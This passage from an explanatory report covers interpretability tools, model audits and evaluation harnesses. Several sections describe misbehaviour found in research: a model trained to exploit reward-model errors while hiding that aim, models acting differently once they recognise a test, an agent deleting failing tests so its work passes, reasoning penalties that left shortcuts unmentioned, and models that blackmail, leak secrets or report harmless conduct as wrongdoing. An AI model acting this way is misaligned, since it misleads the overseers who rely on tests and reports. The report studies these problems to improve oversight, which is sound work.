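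A hook is a function that runs whenever the model's calculation reaches a chosen point. It receives the activation at that point and can save it, or replace it with a changed version that the rest of the model then uses. PyTorch has its own hooks, but researchers have to write one for each point they want to reach. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where increasing three numbers inside a Llama model makes it write "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes six lines of code with PyTorch's hooks and three with the paper's library, nnsight.

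### Copying one activation

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects an answer. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for another interpretability library, applies it to GPT-2 small:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and save all the activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which is the same except that Mary gives the bag. The right answer is now "John".
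3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from step 1.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "John" back towards "Mary".
5. Repeat with other activations.

This code does step 3 for the list of numbers at the name after the comma, just before layer 5:

```python
def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 10, :] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, 10, :]
    return activation

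model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
```

To measure the change, researchers use logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.55 higher than the logit for "John", the model considers "Mary" e^3.55, or about 35, times as likely. In the tutorial, the average difference over eight prompts is 3.55 for the clean prompts and −3.55 for the corrupted ones. The usual score puts these two results at 1 and 0:

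score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The last two rows of this table are invented examples:

| Run | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 3.55 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −3.55 | 0 |
| A patch that restores much of the answer | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| A patch that makes the answer worse | −4.26 | −0.10 |

The two prompts differ only in the name after the comma, and patching that name in the early layers restores almost the whole clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the model moves the information to the last word of the prompt, where it makes its prediction, so after that a patch has to go there instead. Trying every combination of 12 layers and 15 positions takes 180 patched runs. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

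### What a patch can miss

Patching reveals only the parts of a model that process the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts about the shops need a person's name at the end, so the experiment cannot show how the model predicts that a name comes next.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying also matters. If a model needs two heads to produce an answer, copying just one head's clean activation into the corrupted run changes nothing, so both heads appear irrelevant. Copying either head's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the answer, so this direction finds both. If either head is enough by itself, only copying clean activations into the corrupted run, one head at a time, finds both.

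Some heads also act as backups. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, when one part of the model was disabled, other parts restored about 70 percent of its effect. At that rate, disabling a head that raises the logit difference by 2.0 would lower the difference by only 0.6, and the head would look less important than it is. Similarly, if a developer disables the head behind a harmful answer, a backup may still produce the answer.

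Results can also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the layers where a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts about landmarks. The highest patching effect was two to five times as large when they added random noise to the landmark's name as when they swapped in another landmark. They recommend swapping, because noise can push a model into states that never occur in normal use.

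### The work that libraries save

TransformerLens gives hook points standard names, so researchers can run the same experiment on many models. Until recently, its maintainers had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library, which took a lot of work and could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and needs only an adapter for each architecture. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new version supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, while version 2.0 started with about two dozen model families.

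Researchers also need hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory. Their National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share them. Researchers can send an nnsight experiment to NDIF by adding one setting to the code.

The service is meant to help researchers study more capable models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 percent. Better open models were available, so researchers probably used weaker ones partly because they lacked computing power and engineering time. NDIF counts 32 papers that have used its service, though some of them might have been written without it.

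Other tools help researchers interpret the activations they have collected. A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a list of thousands. Ideally, a person can recognise what each feature represents, such as scam emails. Researchers can use SAELens to train SAEs, or to load a ready-made one in a few lines of code.

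Google DeepMind has published ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that data for one month would cost $2.2 million, more than most university groups could spend. The company reports that researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study false statements by models, identify secret information stored in a model and train safer models.

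Neuronpedia, a free website, saves researchers from building their own displays. It lets them search more than 50 million features, read the text that activates each one and strengthen a feature to see how the model's answers change. It also hosts graphs made with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). These graphs partly reveal the steps between a prompt and an answer. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might connect "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin". A later version of the software uses nnsight to work with many more models, according to Neuronpedia.

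Some of the largest gains in speed come from software built for commercial use, a spillover from capability work to interpretability. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a new engine for Neuronpedia that processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers on one large model. It runs on vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models to customers. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes adapting a commercial-grade server to collect activations in one overnight run from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

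Nobody seems to have measured how much research time the libraries save, so we cannot calculate D. Their design and funding do point towards safety. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists helping to create safe and aligned AI as one of the library's purposes, and Neuronpedia's funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. However, anyone can use the tools, and *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) invites people to build on the site for projects "both safety-related and not".

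### Searching for a hidden objective

A good test of these tools is to hide a problem in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described such a test at Anthropic. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to exploit such errors and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to find the hidden objective.

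The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data. With only four teams, we cannot tell how much the SAEs contributed. Outside auditors rarely have a company's training data, so they might do worse.

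Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) may make auditors less dependent on that data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours descriptions that include it.

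In an automated test, AI agents looked for the problem in a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with NLAs did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without the training data. According to a summary by Noqta, agents with NLAs identified the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for agents using other methods.

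Anthropic also uses such methods on models before releasing them. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on testing published with the model in September 2025, described features that represent being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Test results can therefore make a model look safer than it will be in normal use.

Noqta reports a similar concern from Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in about 16 percent of tasks involving destructive code and 26 percent of coding benchmark prompts. In conversations that real users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1 percent.

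These percentages are estimates. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that NLA descriptions can contain false claims, so auditors should confirm them in other ways. The model that writes the descriptions might also infer that a prompt looks artificial when the audited model has made no such inference. The article also warns that developers might reward models for innocent-looking descriptions, which could teach the models to satisfy the auditor instead of behaving well.

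NLAs have also helped researchers diagnose ordinary defects. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Researchers used NLAs to find the training data responsible. Fixing such a defect improves the product, so some of the benefit counts as capability.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

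SAEs have been less useful for some practical tasks than many researchers hoped. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

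*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods could match SAEs at several tasks, including detecting poor-quality data. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, compared ways of steering a model so that its answers involve a chosen concept. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, such as asking for the concept in the prompt.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was partly unfair to SAEs. They chose and labelled the features with their own supervised method and got results close to those of LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with little compute. This suggests the original test used poorly chosen features. But a researcher who already has labelled examples of what to look for can train a probe on them directly.

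It has also been hard to tell whether SAEs are improving. One common measure asks an AI system to describe a feature, then checks how well the description predicts which text will activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs often score about as well on models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, as on trained models. This may be because some features just respond to particular words, which are easy to describe whether or not the model does anything useful with them.

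*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the usual indirect measures did not reliably lead to gains on practical ones. A team that trusted the indirect measures could therefore believe it understood a model much better than it did.

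These results are consistent with the audits. A probe works well when researchers know what they want to detect and have examples of it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no examples, but can use a list of features or a written description to decide where to look. Probes currently seem better for detecting known kinds of harm.

The setbacks also matter more for some libraries than for others. SAELens and Gemma Scope are useful mainly if SAEs are. But TransformerLens and nnsight make it easier to collect activations, which researchers still need to train probes.

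### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best-known example of spillover from interpretability to capability involves induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. If "Anna Petrova" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later, an induction head can find the earlier "Anna" and copy the word after it. Language models use such heads to continue patterns that appear only in the prompt.

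Researchers used this idea when designing H3, an architecture meant to replace most of a model's attention heads with state space models, which need less computation. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, so when a text grows from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, attention needs about 1,000 times as much computation, while state space models need only about 47 times as much. But earlier state space models were worse at language.

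To find out why, the designers tested small models on two artificial tasks: continuing a pattern as an induction head does, and looking up a value that had appeared with a given key. Earlier state space models did poorly, so the designers added parts that let H3 compare tokens and store earlier ones. H3 then solved both tasks almost as well as attention. Its successor, Hyena, built on this work.

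*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* documents how the H3 and Hyena architectures drew on interpretability research. H3's designers wrote that they had based their sketch of an attention model on the induction heads paper. The Hyena paper stated that the work "would not have been possible without" several earlier lines of research, including research on how language models work internally.

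Hyena Hierarchy reports that its model matched an ordinary language model with 20 percent less training computation on texts of 2,000 tokens. At that rate, the same amount of computation would allow 25 percent more training, a gain of ln 1.25, or 0.22. Interpretability accounts for only part of this gain, because Hyena also depended on faster algorithms and years of earlier work on state space models. The tests used small models, and the saving may be different at larger sizes. Researchers had used similar lookup tasks before anyone described induction heads, so H3's designers might have found the same weakness without the interpretability work.

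According to the case study, H3 and Hyena were unlikely to bring advanced AI much closer, and nothing about these two architectures clearly contradicts that. But related ideas have lasted. The designers of Mamba, a later state space model, also tested it on an induction task, and one of them had worked on H3. Larson lists Mamba and several hybrid architectures among the models TransformerLens now supports, although support for them is still preliminary.

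A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* pointed out that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail to last. Commenters listed exceptions including attention and residual connections (which let each layer add to earlier results instead of replacing them), and nearly every modern language model uses both. The average spillover therefore depends heavily on rare successes, and one modest case tells us little about it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more broadly that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements".

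In all these cases, the findings spread through published research, so capability researchers could use them without an interpretability library. Free libraries still make such findings more likely because they let more people look for them.

### Whether to publish

Concern about H3 helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's 2023 discussion, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps by which a model reaches its answers. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that a better basic understanding of neural networks would often suggest ways to make them more capable. They concluded that there was no general answer, and that researchers should compare how much each piece of work would help alignment with how much it could help capability.

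On that view, a researcher might publish a way to detect lies by one model but hesitate to publish an explanation of why all large models waste half their training. But people often can't predict how a finding will be used. The researchers who described induction heads were explaining how existing models learn from a prompt, and H3's designers used that work to plan a different kind of model.

One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* saw no need for special caution about interpretability. The commenter argued that researchers can withhold a result if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities, but that this is true in any field. The commenter compared this with nuclear physics, where scientists kept certain findings secret because they had a specific reason to expect a bomb.

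Another commenter was more worried, because improving models seems easier than understanding them and employs far more people. Even if a paper helped safety and capability researchers equally, the capability researchers might be quicker to use it. This commenter preferred invitation-only workshops. A small group can share sensitive results there, but it loses the help of outsiders who might notice mistakes.

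The recent history of SAEs is a strong argument for open research. Researchers at several universities and companies could test the method because others had published the code and the trained SAEs, and they found serious weaknesses. If the work had stayed inside a few companies, they might have relied on SAEs to detect harmful prompts when a simple probe would have worked better. Withholding a finding makes more sense when it offers a clear way to make training cheaper and does little for safety.

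Authors may be too generous when they judge whether their own papers improve safety more than capabilities. In 2023 Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a set of methods for finding patterns in activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. They included a self-assessment based on a form by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, two of the paper's authors. On the form, authors explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, then describe, as a counterargument, how it could speed up capabilities.

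One of the paper's main results could count as progress in either safety or capability. The methods raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues presented this as progress on honesty. But a model that answers more questions correctly is also more useful, and some safety scores correlate strongly with a model's general capabilities. The form at least makes the authors' reasoning public, so others can dispute it. A capability researcher could also fill in the form without seeing the authors' answers, and any disagreement would show where the authors need better evidence.

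## Evaluation harnesses

An evaluation harness is software that runs a model on a set of tasks and scores the results in a repeatable way. Researchers need one to produce figures like Zou and colleagues' 18-point gain on TruthfulQA. Companies use them to test whether a new model is better at mathematics and whether it is safe to release. Most of the evidence on whether AI safety is keeping up with capability therefore comes from harnesses, and their scores depend on details that are easy to overlook.

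### The parts of a harness

| Part | What it does | Example: testing an agent that repairs software |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Supplies the questions or jobs | Programs with known bugs |
| Prompt or agent set-up | Turns each item into instructions and gives an agent its tools | A description of the bug, a command line and a limit of 50 steps |
| Sandbox | Keeps the model's actions away from real systems | A temporary computer with no internet access |
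| Scorer | Turns the result into a number | Tests that pass only if the bug is gone |
| Log | Keeps a record of what happened | Every command and reply |

A simple question-and-answer test doesn't need a sandbox. In Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a complete test can be this short:

```python
@task
def poison_advice():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json"),
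        solver=generate(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The dataset is the set of tasks. The solver is the prompt or agent set-up, which here just sends each question to the model. The scorer uses a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the correct one. Unless the researcher names a separate grader, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers. Inspect writes the log automatically.

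The log lets other people check a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its own tests, so a reader can see whether a model gave a wrong answer or the scorer misread a right one.

### One question, five scores

Suppose an item asks what to do after swallowing bleach. Answer A is "Make yourself sick". Answer B, which is correct, is "Call a poison centre and rinse your mouth". The same model can pass or fail, depending on how the harness asks and scores the question:

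| Prompt and scorer | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show both answers and ask for a letter | "B" | Right |
| Show only the question and compare the log probabilities of the two answers | −9 for A, −12 for B | Wrong |
| Do the same, but divide by the number of characters | −0.50 for A, −0.29 for B | Right |
| Ask for a free reply and search it for a letter | "Don't make yourself sick. Call a poison centre." | Wrong |
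| Give that reply to a second model to grade | "Correct" | Right |

The second method favours A because A is shorter, and every extra word makes a text less probable. Dividing by length corrects for this. The letter search fails because it counts the "a" in "a poison centre" as answer A. If 50 questions in a set of 1,000 have problems like these, the choice of method can change the total score by five percentage points.

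Real harnesses differ in these ways. Epoch AI compared four popular libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and they used different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words), according to The Decoder. The agent set-up can matter even more. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent with Epoch AI's set-up and 76.3 percent in OpenAI's own report, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). If we measure capability as tasks per failure, that difference is a gain of ln(32/23.7), or 0.30, with no change to the model.

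Comparing scores from different sources is risky. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a way to merge many benchmarks into one scale, notes that results from outside sources generally don't use the same set-up for every model.

### What the main harnesses are for

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its *Language Model Evaluation Harness* so that researchers could test language models with the same public prompts across papers. The harness covers more than 60 academic benchmarks, and EleutherAI lists NVIDIA and Cohere among its users. Most of its well-known benchmarks measure ability. A user can switch from letters to full answers by changing one word in a command. The harness also ran the tests behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models until Hugging Face retired it in 2025. vLLM, the fast program for running models that Neuronpedia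 adopted, occasionally gives different outputs from Hugging Face's library, so EleutherAI provides a script to compare them.

Inspect came from a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and it is better suited to agents that use tools in a sandbox. But it works just as well for ordinary ability tests, such as those Epoch AI runs in mathematics, science and programming. The official version of AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, runs on Inspect too.

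Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to find problems that have no fixed test. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. An AI auditor then simulates the users and tools in a long conversation with the model under test, and another model grades the transcript. In a trial on 14 models, Anthropic found that some tried to report supposed wrongdoing even when it was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Two months later Anthropic released Bloom, which is better for estimating how often a chosen kind of behaviour occurs. It generates many situations that might provoke the behaviour. Both tools rely on an AI grader that can make mistakes.

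Petri and Bloom probably help safety more than capability, because they are built to find bad behaviour. The two general harnesses save work for anyone who tests models, so their differential effect, D, is probably near zero. What people learn from any of these tools depends on whether the safety tests measure something other than ability.

### How closely safety scores follow ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this across dozens of models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For 26 chat models, they did the following:

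1. They collected each model's scores on 12 ability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's weighted sum is its capabilities score.
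3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The capabilities score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. The score seems a reasonable summary of general ability, since it accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' ability scores and ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for one of the larger Mixtral models.

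The third step gives the benchmark's capabilities correlation. With n models and no ties, it is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places. S is then 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. A correlation of −100 percent means that the models' safety ranking is the exact reverse of their capability ranking.

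Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. These are some of the values for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
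| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about deliberately difficult sentences | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by an AI model | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resistance to computer-generated attack prompts | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
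| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks studied correlated closely with general ability. Scores often correlated just as closely with training compute, with a correlation of 83.1 percent for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore expect a larger model to score better on TruthfulQA even if the company did no safety research.

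The results would have been hard to guess from the benchmarks' descriptions. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a correlation with general capability of −37.3 percent on its ambiguous questions and 76.8 percent on those with enough information to answer. The second set is mostly a reading test, and its designers included it only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

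They recommend that:

- anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation
- designers should look for safety properties that don't simply improve with ability
- developers should claim better safety only if safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain

They also suggest that researchers spend less time on problems that larger models are likely to solve anyway. This is sensible if the larger models arrive before the problems do serious harm.

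### How the scorer changes the correlation

Scores on a safety test can rise with a model's ability merely because of how the harness calculates them. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time but always claims 80 percent confidence, while model B is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent. B is perfectly calibrated even though it is right less often than A, which is underconfident.

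One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

| | Calibration term | Accuracy term | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
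| Model B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

A ranks first on the Brier score because it is more accurate, but B ranks first in the last column, which shows the square root of the calibration term. In Ren and colleagues' data on language models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for calibration error. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model when accuracy stays about the same.

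That is also why the correlation for TruthfulQA doesn't settle the argument over Zou and colleagues' 18-point gain, which they achieved without training a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate a method's effect. But they expect people to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular, because training a more capable model is often the simplest way to raise the score.

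### Results on newer models

The closest later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measured ability with GPQA Diamond and with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It tests the same idea as Ren and colleagues but does not repeat their benchmarks, so it is not a replication.

They again found that the scorer matters. R-Judge gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right:

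F1 = 2 × (share caught × share right) / (share caught + share right)

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 percent of its warnings are right because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. This program can't tell safe records from unsafe ones, yet it scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could do so to some extent. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated with MMLU at only 0.16.

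AgentHarm has nearly the opposite problem, because an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but on R-Judge it called 96 percent of the harmless records unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence. If so, a more capable version could be more dangerous without being more willing to do harm.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlations can change a lot as more models are added. The correlation between recognising harmless records and MMLU fell from 0.85 for their first nine models to 0.16 for 20. More capable models seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between ability and safety for 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 for 40 models, though the difference could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat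 models is also small, so their moderate correlations deserve less trust than their extreme ones.

Among models from the same company, the correlation between ability and safety averaged close to zero. Models of similar ability from different companies often had quite different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter. But Wang and colleagues tested only a few models from each company and ran each test only once per model.

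Some of the tests are also out of date. Ren and colleagues treated GPQA as a test for research on supervising AI and reported a capabilities correlation of 77.7 percent. Epoch AI now considers it saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it barely separates them. Among those models, its correlation with capabilities could fall simply because their scores differ so little.

### Whether a high correlation is bad

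A test whose scores rise with capability may still measure something people need. If a hospital uses a model to check doses, patients are safer when the model knows more about medicines, whether or not that knowledge came from safety research. The hospital should therefore look at the score before buying the model. But the score doesn't show that the developer did anything special for safety, or that the model is safe in other ways. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models avoided more misconceptions but also knew more that could help someone make biological weapons.

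The correlation can also have causes other than ability. Large companies can afford both bigger models and more safety training, so their models may do well on both kinds of test for separate reasons. Comparing models within each company, as Wang and colleagues do, checks for this better than ranking all companies' models together.

A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. A strongly negative correlation isn't necessarily a fault in the test either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people may reasonably judge less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that several reported more misbehaviour,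 or more vulnerability to attack, in more capable models.

The capabilities correlation is therefore much more useful for deciding who deserves credit for a better score than for deciding whether to use a particular model.

### The balance of safety and capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the self-assessment form that Zou and colleagues later filled in. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they recommend that researchers measure and report how much a method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general ability. They consider a method good if it improves the balance between the two. They call an incidental gain in ability a "capabilities externality", which is a form of spillover.

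Suppose a team starts with model A and tries two methods, which produce models B and C:

| | Dangerous requests answered | Ordinary tasks failed | D compared with A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | – |
| Model B | 10% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Model C | 10% | 15% | 0 |

Here safety is the number of dangerous requests per harmful answer, and capability is the number of ordinary tasks per failure. B and C do equally well on a safety test, but only B raises safety relative to capability. C may still be the better product, and whether it makes the world safer depends on what people do with the extra capability.

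The main example is anomaly detection, in which a model detects inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate, so the two can improve separately.

Hendrycks and Mazeika address the objection that researchers need more capable models to study some safety problems. They reply that plenty of other safety problems remain, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities, since so many people already do. Their reply is convincing for a small safety team, which can study each new model soon after its release, but less so if the problem first appears in a model that a company keeps private.

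They also reject the argument that a well-meaning company should race to build powerful AI first. They doubt it could reliably keep its lead, and they think the same money might reduce risk more if the company spent it on safety research.

### From a test to a training target

Once a harness can score a task automatically, a developer can use the task to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Training can reuse the harness's task set, sandbox and scorer. So programming tasks written to measure a dangerous ability could also help a developer increase it.

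Training on a test also makes the test less informative. If developers train a model on a published set of dangerous requests, it will learn to refuse those requests but may still answer other dangerous ones. Ren and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Flaws in the scorer become more serious too. Suppose a model has to fix bugs, and the scorer checks only whether the tests pass. In 10 percent of its attempts, the model deletes the tests that fail, which always earns a pass. Its honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 10 pass through the shortcut and 27 honestly, so shortcuts make up 27 percent of the successes. If training simply makes the model imitate its successful attempts, and honest attempts don't get any better, the share of attempts that use the shortcut grows quickly:

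| Round of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 10% | 37% |
| After one round | 27% | 49% |
| After two rounds | 55% | 69% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 86% |

The pass rate more than doubles, although the model is no better at fixing bugs. In real training, honest attempts usually improve as well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait like this more common.

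An obvious response is to penalise the model for planning shortcuts in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

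If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that the model's behavior was improving when it was getting worse.

This small training run did not contribute to any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google gives this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows the same rule can use the reasoning as a separate check on the scorer, although the model may still leave things out of it.

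### Models that recognise a test

A harness gives misleading results if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and programming sessions, and was asked questions such as whether the user seemed to need the answer. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

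The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These scores measure only what models can do when asked directly, so they don't measure how often models think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether they act on it.

Some models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which is one reason Anthropic looks for signs of recognition in a model's activations.

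To see how much this could matter, suppose a model leaks private data in 10 percent of the situations it believes are real, but in only 1 percent of those it takes for tests. Its successor behaves the same way but is better at telling them apart:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests it recognises | 80% | 95% |
| Real situations it mistakes for tests | 20% | 5% |
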